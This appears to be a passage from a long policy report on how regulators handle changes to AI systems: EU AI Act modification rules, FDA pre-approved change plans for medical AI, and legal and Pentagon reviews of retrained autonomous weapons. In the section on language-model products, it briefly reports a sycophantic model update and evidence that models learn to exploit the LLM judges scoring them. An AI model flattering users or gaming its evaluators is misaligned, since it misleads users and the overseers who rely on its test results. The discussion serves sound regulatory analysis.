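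The best argument for the threshold is that companies can work out beforehand whether they meet it, and thousands of small firms avoid duties meant for model developers. Hacker and Holweg, writing about another of the Commission's computing thresholds, call such figures crude but consider the alternatives, such as benchmark scores and model size, equally crude. The threshold also determines only who counts as the model's provider. If the firm's fine-tuning weakened a high-risk assistant, that fine-tuning could still be a substantial modification of the system, however little computing it took. The main gap is therefore small but dangerous fine-tunes outside the high-risk uses, and the hate-speech model could be one of them.

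To close this gap, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a computing threshold with *consequence scanning*, which means considering what risks a modification might introduce or increase. This should identify the hate-speech model. It would be less reliable for the council's fine-tune, because a firm reviewing thousands of polite letters would have little reason to expect more harmful answers.

Another of Hacker and Holweg's proposals would deal with that case better. The original developer would test the base model in general conditions, and the modifier would test its own version in the setting where people will use it. Keeping a copy of the base model would allow a direct comparison. If the base model refused a request and the fine-tuned version complied, the modifier would have good evidence that its own changes caused the difference. The comparison could also help settle claims for damages,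 since Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to count as a manufacturer under EU product liability law.

### Permitted changes that mislead users

A change can cause harm without being a substantial modification. Ferrario and Hatherley are concerned with *update opacity*, which arises when a system gives a new answer to the same input after an update and its users cannot tell why. Suppose a recruiter knows that her screening tool underrates people who have changed careers, so she gives them a second look. A planned retraining corrects this fault, but the tool now underrates people with foreign qualifications. The recruiter keeps correcting for the old fault and misses the new one. The Act requires no new assessment if the retraining stayed within the limits the vendor set.

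Publishing a technical record of the update might not help a user. She may not have time to find the relevant entry, or it may describe the change in terms she cannot apply to her work. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore separate the question of whether a change requires regulatory action from the question of whether users need to hear about it.

They describe a system at time t by a list of measurements, m(t), which might include accuracy, robustness and the quality of human oversight. A function L uses these measurements to assign the system to one of a few levels, T(t) = L(m(t)). In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measurement and the levels are divided at 0.68 and 0.9. A fall from 0.97 to 0.91 leaves the system in the top level, while a fall to 0.89 moves it down and calls for action such as reassessment or a return to the earlier version. Further thresholds within each level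 determine when to tell users. The fall from 0.97 to 0.91 could be large enough to justify telling the recruiter, even though the system remains approved.

The method works only if the provider measures what users rely on. Suppose the tool makes yes-or-no decisions and is right 90% of the time before and after an update. If the two versions make mistakes on entirely different applicants, they disagree in 20% of cases, but a profile that records only accuracy shows no change. Ferrario and Hatherley allow for many measurements, including performance for particular groups, and accept that there is no single correct way to choose them. The provider would also have to talk to recruiters, because its test results cannot show which applicants recruiters have learned to check twice.

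## Approving changes to medical AI in advance

The EU's exemption for changes determined in advance does not specify how detailed the provider's plan must be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, has been much more specific. A manufacturer can describe future changes, and the tests they must pass, when it first applies to sell an AI device. If the FDA authorises this *predetermined change control plan* along with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without applying again.

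### The ordinary rule

Without a plan, a manufacturer generally has to file a new application, called a marketing submission, when a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it may only have to keep a record. Retraining a diagnostic model can easily count as a significant change, because it may alter which patients the software flags.

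Carvalho points out in *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) that approval of AI devices sometimes takes more than a year. A manufacturer that improves its model several times a year would either wait for approval each time or leave an older model in use. In December 2022, Congress gave a legal basis to predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers get changes approved in advance. The FDA explains the details in its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025.

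### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. It states how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass mark for each test beforehand.
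- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how one change affects another, and describes the effect of making them all.

The FDA expects the manufacturer to plan tests of the entire device, where applicable, and not just the changed component. These tests cover each change individually and the planned changes combined. In effect, the manufacturer re-assesses the whole system using a method that the regulator has already examined. However, the device may be part of a larger system, and the FDA suggests considering tests with other equipment that supplies the software's input or acts on its output. Such a test would have helped in CERRE's imaginary hospital, but only if the vendor of the risk scores had known about the ward alarm.

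The manufacturer also has to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified one. Suppose a plan allows accuracy to fall by up to 5 percentage points, and each update lowers it by 3. If each version were compared only with the previous one, every update would pass, and after four updates the device would be 12 points less accurate. The second update would fail a comparison with the original because the total loss would be 6 points.

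### Which changes qualify

Planned changes have to keep the device within its intended use and should maintain or improve its safety or effectiveness. The FDA lists three main kinds of change: improving performance by retraining on the same type of data, accepting new sources of input or a few new inputs, and adapting the device to a particular group within the original patient population. The table draws on the FDA's hypothetical examples.

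| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining to reduce false alarms without an unacceptable loss of sensitivity | Claiming that the alarm can predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Use on phones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use of thermal images, or a version for patients |
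| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Imaging system that highlights possible cancer | Faster detection without an unacceptable loss of accuracy | Use with patients outside the intended population |

In the first example, the manufacturer retrains the model for another purpose and discovers by accident that the model can predict instability. The manufacturer cannot advertise this new ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

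If a change is not in the plan, the ordinary rule applies, so a minor change may still need no submission. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer did not follow the protocol, the change will probably need one. Revising the plan generally requires a submission too. The guidance is not binding, but if a manufacturer breaks an authorised plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

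### Retraining a chest X-ray model

Another of the FDA's examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer designed and tested it for particular X-ray machines, and plans to retrain the model to find more misplaced tubes and to support more makes of machine. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so those below are invented.

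The manufacturer collects new X-rays from several hospitals, including some with the additional machines. Clinicians determine where each tube lies, following a procedure in the plan. The manufacturer sets aside some of the images for testing, and the people who train the model cannot access them. These test images include 1,200 of misplaced tubes, half from the current machines and half from the additional ones. The manufacturer retrains the model on the remaining images and then runs the tests.

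| Test | Pass mark in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes found, current machines | At least 90%, and clearly above the old version's 85% | 91%: pass |
| Correctly placed tubes wrongly flagged | No more than 12% | 10%: pass |
| Misplaced tubes found, new machines | Demonstrably within 5 points of the result on current machines | 87%: fail |

The last result does not pass, because the manufacturer has not shown that the gap is under 5 points. The measured gap is 4 points (87% against 91%), but with 600 images in each group, the true gap could plausibly be as large as 7 points.

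The manufacturer has to record the failure and look for the cause. If the cause is unrelated to the plan, such as a computer fault that corrupted some of the images, the manufacturer may run the test again. If the model really performs worse on the new machines, the manufacturer cannot add them. It can still release the retrained model for the current machines, as long as the plan treats the two changes separately.

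Repeated attempts at a test need some control because a version that is not good enough may eventually pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and a manufacturer tries ten, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. If the manufacturer reuses the same images, developers can gradually learn what the test contains, so the FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

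When the manufacturer releases the retrained model, it updates the labelling with the new performance figures, a description of the change and the data behind it. The labelling should not mention the additional machines, since the released version does not support them. The FDA also asks whether users can read the new labelling before they install an update, whether they can decline the update, and whether the manufacturer can restore the previous version. A radiologist who has learned the old model's mistakes would need some of this information to avoid the update opacity that Ferrario and Hatherley describe.

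If the manufacturer later trained the same model to find collapsed lungs, it would need to file a new submission, even if the new function used the same images and was just as accurate.

### A lung-disease tool changed under its plan

Evidence is scarce on devices that manufacturers have changed under a plan. One published case is Fibresolve, which analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024. The second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to the original model if any of these is missing.

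Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, up from 34, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, up from 188. These differences are too small to show that the new version is better, but the plan required only good evidence that it was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so the update passed.

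A margin of 10 percentage points is generous for a device with a sensitivity of 41%. A new version with a true sensitivity of 32% would have been within the margin, even though it would have missed more than a fifth of the patients the old one found. The plan also set minimum performance levels, but the one for sensitivity was only 30%.

Testing both versions on the same patients makes the comparison more precise. But these were also the patients in the study that supported the original authorisation, and their data came from 2005 to 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include staff of the manufacturer, Imvaria, acknowledge that this was not an independent test on new patients. They measured accuracy on stored scans, which cannot show how patients fared after hospitals switched to the updated version. There appears to be no independent published evidence on that for any device updated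 under a plan.

### How many devices have plans

Most authorised AI devices do not have a predetermined change control plan. The number of authorised devices grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a peer-reviewed count published in 2025, found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. The share could have risen later, because the final guidance appeared only in December 2024. But Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, also found that most manufacturers were not using plans. They called this a "missed opportunity" to improve devices, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in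 *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

The work involved may put manufacturers off. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that a plan takes substantial effort at the start and doubts whether updates will necessarily arrive sooner. Baumhardt (2025) explains in *Small Change* that a manufacturer also cannot establish its first plan through the Special 510(k), a simplified submission for changes to its own device. Some manufacturers may not expect to make many significant changes.

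Outsiders usually must rely on a device's public summary to learn what its plan allows. The FDA recommends that the summary list the planned changes, the tests, the performance required and how users will hear about updates, but manufacturers can withhold trade secrets. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, 73 reported patients' sex and only 26 their race or ethnicity. Without knowing who was in the first test, a hospital can hardly tell whether an update has made the device worse for a particular group. The Fibresolve study gives the plan's margin and minimum levels, but not the full details of the model and its training, which it describes as proprietary.

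### Approving a test instead of a change

The main objection to plans is that the FDA authorises them before the changed device exists, when nobody can know how it will behave. The reply is that the FDA approves the test each change must pass, and a change that fails never reaches patients.

The reply is stronger than it may appear, because FDA reviewers judging a new submission would also depend heavily on the manufacturer's tests. Under a plan, the manufacturer must still produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it on file, but patients lose the FDA's review of that evidence before release. The FDA also does not intend to review a properly planned change later, even when the manufacturer files a submission for something else.

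Outside examination matters most when a change has an effect that the manufacturer did not anticipate in its plan. In the FDA's intensive-care example, the manufacturer noticed its model's unexpected ability. An unexpected fault could be harder to spot, especially if none of the planned tests measured it. The reply therefore depends on how well the tests cover the ways a device can fail. A feeding tube is either in the right place or not, so a good set of test images can reveal most failures of the software that checks its placement.

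Plans also leave much to negotiation between the manufacturer and the FDA. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) criticizes current guidance for not specifying how to measure safety and effectiveness over time. It proposes that regulators require manufacturers to keep showing that certain risks stay within fixed limits, with more frequent reviews for devices close to those limits. This would catch some problems that appear only in use, but again only those that someone has chosen to measure.

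### Products built on language models

The council's assistant is not a medical device, but its software firm could write the same kind of plan. It might let the firm adopt the vendor's next model if the model passed a fixed set of tests. The firm would have to use dated versions so it could test the new model before any claimant received a letter from it. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for managing clinical AI, describes the FDA's approach as tying a product to a declared version of the model.

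Dated versions would leave some problems unsolved. Under the FDA's method, a manufacturer whose update fails a test keeps the old version, but the firm could do so only until the vendor retired it. The firm also could not fill in much of the protocol, because it does not know what data the vendor will use or how the vendor will train the next model. The plan would therefore rest almost entirely on the final tests. The firm could describe the planned change only as "the vendor's next model", which is much vaguer than "the same model, retrained on more X-rays of the same kind".

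Those final tests are also harder to write, because the assistant can produce any letter, including one that is wrong, misleading or cruel, or that agrees too readily with the claimant. The sycophantic GPT-4o update would have been approved under a plan built on OpenAI's release tests. Such tests are easier to write for a language model with a narrow job. If a hospital used one only to sort radiology reports into "tube misplaced" and "tube correctly placed", the manufacturer could measure its errors much as it does for the X-ray software.

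Testing large numbers of open-ended answers usually requires another language model as a judge. A manufacturer that used the same judge to choose an update and to approve it could end up with a model that had learned to score well with that judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites early evidence, mostly from preprints, that models trained on medical scoring guides exploit them and that judges from different model families share errors. A second judge may therefore be a weak check on the first. The paper proposes that manufacturers obtain an independent clinical evaluation of any update selected using a judge, even when an authorised plan covers the update.

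The FDA has not settled these questions. In a 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, it suggested that manufacturers could repeat benchmark tests on modified devices. The FDA expects adjudicators to be independent, and the paper extends this expectation to language models used as adjudicators. It also asks how to evaluate an AI agent that supervises another system. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* notes that the discussion paper does not specify what evidence an update needs if a judge selected it.

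*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes plans for pre-approved changes as the key regulatory tool for medical agents that keep changing themselves after approval. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and suggests limiting their range. But it also recommends that plans cover a small number of specific changes, each linked to its own test, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that decides for itself what to change.

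The method therefore suits a language-model product best when its task is narrow, its answers are easy to check and its builder controls when the switch happens. For the council's assistant, a plan could reasonably cover a faster tool for looking up records or annual changes to benefit rates. Replacing the model should still require a fuller review, because no test for the letters is as complete as the one for feeding tubes.

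## Legal review of weapons that are modified or retrained

Each state checks the legality of its own weapons, usually in secret, and no body like the FDA approves them. When governments drafted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in the 1970s, some proposed an international body to assess new weapons. The idea found little support, according to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), a post by Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja for the Lieber Institute, a West Point centre on the law of war. The drafters settled for Article 36, which leaves the review to the state that wants the weapon.

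### What Article 36 requires

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel are not, although both review weapons. Customary law could still oblige them to do so, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sees problems with that argument because fewer than 20 countries openly conduct reviews and the United States says it does so as a matter of policy. He argues instead for a narrower duty, based on every state's obligation to ensure respect for international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war. This duty would require all states to check a weapon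 against that body of law before they field it.

A reviewer first looks for a treaty or customary rule that bans the type of weapon outright. If there is none, they apply general rules, such as those against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a specific military target. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use and often ends with conditions instead of a plain yes or no.

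Autonomous weapons give the legal reviewer more to assess. Commanders normally decide during an operation whether a target is military, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and what precautions are feasible. If a weapon selects its own targets, the reviewer must also assess whether commanders can still meet those duties when they use it. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well otherwise. The reviewer could approve it with a checklist that limits its use to the good conditions. Retraining could make that checklist out of date, and commanders who followed it might then misuse the weapon.

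### When a modified weapon counts as new

Article 36 covers "new" weapons but does not define "new". A state must review an updated weapon again if the update makes it legally new; otherwise, the earlier review still stands. States that conduct reviews generally accept that some modifications make a weapon new, but they describe the threshold differently.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, a 2016 account of its practice, gives the British rule for modified weapons. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers writing in a personal capacity, describe the American rule in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. Lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave their view in 2019. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of the law on cyber operations, has its own test, which Tobias Vestner and Nicolò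 Borgesano recommend for AI in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025).

| Source of the test | Changes that call for another review |
|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | Any change in a system's use or capability |
| US Army, according to McKee and Colclough | A modification that substantially changes the intended use or anticipated effects |
| ICRC | A modification that alters the weapon's functions |
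| Buchan | A material change, judged case by case |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, according to Vestner and Borgesano | A significant change, but not a minor one that leaves the operational effects alone |

Under Army Regulation 27-53, a substantial change made by soldiers in the field invalidates the original legal opinion, and a central legal office has to write a new one. Pentagon policy also requires a legal review of modified weapons, and Directive 3000.09 repeats this for autonomous ones. To illustrate his test, Buchan says that software guarding a military's own network needs a new review if engineers alter it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not.

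The UK reviews equipment when the Ministry of Defence commits money to a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the product enters service. Two lawyers sign each review. If they decide an item needs no review, they record that decision and consider whether the item changes the performance of anything it will be connected to. A new radio may not count as a means of warfare, but fitting it to an aircraft could still reopen the aircraft's review.

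### Tanks covered in tyres

In May 2025, lawyers and engineers at a symposium on the future of warfare discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks. The attackers' sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military targets, so the targeting software needs an update. McKee and Colclough, who recount the scenario, expect armies to need such updates within hours in some cases, because the enemy will keep changing its disguises. They cite Ukraine, where each side quickly responds to the other's innovations with new ones.

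Under the British test, retraining the model to recognise these tanks would probably require a review, because it changes what the weapon can do. It is less clear whether the American test would require one, because the intended use is still to find tanks and the anticipated effects are the same as long as the retraining works as planned. McKee and Colclough want the Army to decide when retraining on new enemy tactics requires another review.

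Retraining could easily have an unplanned effect. For example, the model might learn to treat tyres carried on a vehicle as a sign that it is a tank. In an invented example, the old model mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. The retrained model has the same error rate on ordinary vehicles but mistakes one in 20 of those carrying tyres. If the unit tested both versions on 2,000 civilian vehicles, 20 of them carrying tyres, the old model would make two mistakes on average and the new one about three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

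A test on civilian vehicles with tyres would be much more informative, but the unit needs enough of them. If it tests the model on 30 and the model makes no mistakes, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, it would need about 300 vehicles with no mistakes. A lawyer can read such a result in minutes, but the enemy may change its disguise again before the unit has collected the images.

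McKee and Colclough object that the Army's central office is a single point of failure and cannot keep up with innovation at the front. They suggest three remedies:

- *Local first review:* a unit's own legal adviser makes a preliminary review, and final approval moves up the legal chain as the weapon matures.
- *Delegated review of changes:* headquarters reviews the base system, and lawyers in the theatre of war review modifications to it.
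- *A fast central board:* headquarters keeps the decision but sets priorities and speeds up critical cases, perhaps with AI to help screen requests.

Local review would be the quickest. An adviser in the field may also know things that headquarters does not, such as that farmers nearby weigh down plastic sheeting with old tyres. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, experts to consult, or enough knowledge of international law beyond the law of war. A preliminary approval also matters as much as a final one if soldiers use the weapon before the final review. Britain allows oral reviews of urgent equipment, with fuller advice to follow, but its process relies on specialist lawyers in a central office.

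Delegation could solve more of the evidence problem if headquarters decided beforehand what units in the theatre must test. Its approval might cover "new disguises for vehicles the system already targets" and set pass marks and a comparison with the baseline, much as an FDA plan does for a medical device. Engineers could collect thousands of pictures of loaded civilian vehicles in peacetime, so the unit would only need to photograph the disguised tanks. McKee and Colclough do not specify tests of this kind. Some changes would also fall outside any such plan because they depend on what the enemy does. If the enemy began to move ammunition in ambulances, which the law specially protects, retraining the weapon to attack ambulances would raise a new legal question that could not be settled by testing.

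A central board would keep expertise together and could treat similar cases alike. It would shorten the wait for a lawyer but would not produce any test results. Automatic screening could miss significant changes, because a request labelled "more pictures of tanks" looks routine. In the experiments on fine-tuning, harmless training data could greatly change a language model's behaviour. Image-recognition models may react differently, but the label alone is not enough to tell whether retraining will change how they behave.

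All three remedies therefore work better if the test results come with the update. Goussac and Liivoja note that manufacturers often hold the performance data reviewers need, and that contracts and trade secrets can block access to it. The barristers at Pump Court Chambers, who sell advice to defence firms, recommend that developers log what each release changes and supply evidence of compliance with each release. A state could write both requirements into the purchase contract.

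Until the results are available, a commander can keep using the approved model and have people identify the disguised tanks, or use the retrained model only where there is no civilian traffic. Either option limits the weapon, and tanks that it misses during the delay may harm soldiers. But the approved model is known to overlook tanks, while the retrained one could have an unknown fault that leads it to attack civilians.

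### Weapons that learn in use

Reviewers can examine a retrained model before soldiers use it, but a weapon that keeps learning after deployment can change during an operation. The ICRC's lawyers argued that deploying such a weapon would in effect invalidate its earlier legal review.

Many lawyers therefore favour repeated reviews in the field. One objection is that Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them, whereas a monthly review could discover that a weapon had already been choosing targets unlawfully for three weeks.

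Repeated reviews can still satisfy the article if each one assesses both what the weapon does now and what it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. The weapon can stay in service until then only if the reviewer is sufficiently certain that all its present behaviours, and any others it could adopt in that time, would be lawful in the intended conditions of use. More frequent reviews reduce the range of behaviours the weapon could adopt between them, as does software that restricts what it can learn. How much learning the law permits therefore depends on how likely that learning is to lead to unlawful behaviour.

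If a weapon learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle, it has become better at the same task and needs no further review, provided the risk to civilians has not risen. If it learns that vehicles slow down near markets and are easier to hit there, it would fire closer to civilians than the reviewer had assumed, which calls for a new review. Engineers could prevent this by building in a minimum distance from civilians that learning cannot alter.

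Learning to recognise targets is much harder to limit, because nobody can list everything the model might come to treat as a tank. For some weapons, any interval between reviews may be too long, and the military would have to switch off the learning until people had tested its results.

If each of 200 drones learns from its own experience, the military may soon have 200 different weapons to review. At one working day per drone, one round of reviews would take 200 working days. The military could instead pool the data, retrain one model and send the same version to every drone. Reviewers would then have one new version to examine but little time to do it, as with the tyres.

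Buchan argues that states need not keep reviewing AI weapons throughout their service lives, because only a material change makes a weapon new. Australia's official guide, by contrast, extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception to use in service. The two approaches may differ less in practice when the weapon learns. Buchan's test would save lawyers' time but would not reduce testing much, since somebody must keep measuring the weapon's behaviour to notice a material change.

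Vestner and Borgesano think militaries could review AI systems the way Germany reviews cyber tools, alongside the planning of the operation. Developers usually tailor a cyber tool to one operation and may modify it often, so reviews can be repeated even during hostilities. This approach fits best when a military adapts a tool for a single known target, because the lawyer can then consider the tool and its use together. It is harder to apply to a targeting model that thousands of soldiers use in different places, because the review can't be tied to a single operation. The approach also relies on lawyers close to the operation, whose technical knowledge Buchan doubts.

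### What counts as one weapon

A modern attack may involve a camera, a model that suggests targets and a guided munition, each from a different supplier. If the state reviews only the munition, lawyers may never examine a change to the camera or the model.

The UK avoids much of this problem by reading Article 36 broadly. It requires review of laser designators, data links and software that processes target data. Buchan reports that the Netherlands and Switzerland review a targeting sensor as part of the missile system it serves. His own test is whether a part is integral to the weapon. He treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it.

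Equipment outside that chain can still be a "means of warfare" if it directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan would therefore include software that helps to choose targets, even if people make the final decision, but not software that maps terrain or steers a ship. According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A decision-support model that does not count as part of the weapon could therefore go without legal review there.

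An invented example shows how three acceptable parts can make an unlawful combination:

- A camera on a drone locates vehicles to within 40 metres. It harms nobody, and that is accurate enough for surveillance.
- A model marks vehicles that look like rocket launchers. Its approval assumes that an analyst checks each suggestion.
- A munition lands within 5 metres of the coordinates it receives and is dangerous out to 20 metres.

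Together they can send a precise munition to a point 45 metres from the launcher. Even if the analyst correctly confirms that the vehicle is a launcher, the strike may hit the house across the street. The combination might be lawful in an empty desert, though wasteful. In a town, nobody could reliably direct it at the launcher, so a reviewer assessing the combination would have to forbid that use or require better coordinates.

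As with the hospital's ward alarm, a more complete specification would help. The munition's approval could state how accurate its coordinates must be, but somebody would still have to check whether the camera meets that condition. The ICRC's lawyers say that nobody can assess a weapon in isolation from how people will use it.

Buchan discusses two systems that, according to press and human rights reports, Israel has used together in its war in Gaza. Lavender marks suspected members of armed groups, including low-ranking ones, and Where's Daddy? tracks targets to their homes. People then decide whether to attack. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attacking someone at home tends to increase the harm, and attacking a low-ranking member offers less advantage. Buchan sees a clear risk of excessive harm and says a legal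 review must require commanders to estimate the harm carefully before each attack. A reviewer who looked only at how accurately Lavender identifies people would miss this risk.

Approvals do not carry over between countries either. The ICRC's guide to Article 36 says that a state buying a weapon cannot simply rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review. The UK reviews even equipment that an ally already uses, because states have different treaty obligations and sometimes interpret the same obligation differently. Buchan adds that a buyer may combine the weapon with equipment that the seller never considered.

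### Modifications in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Their expert group worked from a draft that its chair updated during the talks. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provides that states should review further development or modifications of a weapon if these have "a significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets or on its anticipated effects.

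That wording would cover the tyre update more clearly than the US Army's rule, because retraining the model is meant to change which targets it identifies. The wording does not specify who should conduct the review or what evidence they need. As with the EU's test for a substantial modification, somebody may have to test a change to find out whether the wording covers it.

The draft would have states ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its "mission parameters", including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. These parameters presumably include limits on the area or duration of an attack. It is less clear whether the term also covers how the model recognizes a tank.

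The draft defines an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. This definition favours reviewing the whole combination. The definition, and therefore the provision on modifications, would not cover a model that recommends targets to a person who then decides, although Article 36 may still apply to it.

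The substance of the provision seems to have survived the last round of talks. In September 2026, Peru's delegate stressed the importance of keeping the language on legal reviews, including reviews of substantive modifications, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Denmark's delegate pointed out that the text was a set of elements for a future instrument, not binding treaty language.

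In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two years developing that instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts may recommend a binding protocol, but states did not commit to one. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, WFTV, 2026). Meanwhile, each state will still decide for itself whether a retrained weapon is new.

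## Testing and approving changed autonomous weapons in the United States

In the United States, an autonomous weapon may need the approval of three senior Pentagon officials as well as a legal review. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, sets out when a weapon needs their approval and when a changed weapon needs more testing. Testing and approval follow separate rules, so a retrained weapon can need one without the other.

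### The order to rewrite the directive

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but by early December there was no sign of a new version or a public draft. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's latest plans for autonomous weapons without mentioning an update to the directive. The January 2023 version therefore appears to remain in force.

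The memorandum describes only in general terms what the update must contain. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing, but does not specify how much testing a changed weapon needs.

One of its provisions addresses the silent updates that Abraham and Bucknall traced among commercial vendors. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could stop a vendor from quietly replacing the model inside a military product. However, officials would still need test results to decide whether to approve a replacement, and a vendor might not consider a small fine-tune to be a material modification.

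### Two senior reviews

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once an operator has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. To select targets, the operator must pick out particular ones, such as a specific formation of tanks, rather than tell the weapon to look for tanks in general.

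The first senior review comes before formal development, when the under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff examine the design and test plans. The design must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", keep attacks within the intended time and area, and account for risks to anyone or anything that is not a target. A preliminary legal review must also be complete.

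The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. By then the officials need evidence that the weapon works under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. They also check that:

- operators have adequate training and a full legal review is complete;
- someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, its input data and its use;
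- engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from both reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they engage only objects, such as incoming missiles;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
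- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

These weapons still need a legal review and testing. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews for other weapons too. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, but it means that senior officials no longer check the test results before the weapon is fielded.

The directive does not apply to cyber tools or to systems that are not weapons. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The disagreement matters because a drone becomes autonomous if a software update lets it choose among tanks that no operator has selected, and it may then need senior approval for the first time.

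### When a changed weapon needs approval again

A new version of an approved weapon needs both senior reviews again if it differs so much that the earlier approval does not cover it. The difference can be in the weapon's algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or in the countermeasures the military expects from the enemy.

Only the first of these concerns the software. If the Army approved a drone for open desert and then wanted to use it in towns, the drone would probably need a new approval even if its model hadn't changed. This is stricter than a rule that covers only technical changes, and it fits the evidence that a system's safety depends on its surroundings.

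The tanks covered in tyres are a harder case. Retraining the targeting model to recognise them changes the algorithm, and the tyres are a new countermeasure. But if the senior officials had approved the weapon for use against disguised vehicles, the retrained version might still fall within that approval. As with the EU's test for a substantial modification, much depends on how broad the first approval was.

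The military service that owns the weapon has to submit it for review, so it is the first to judge whether an update is substantial. A Pentagon working group can advise, but only when a service or agency requests it. The directive calls for a written record when a weapon is exempt, but not when an earlier approval is judged to cover an update. A service keen to field an update could decide that the change is small, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out. The Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

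### Testing after a change

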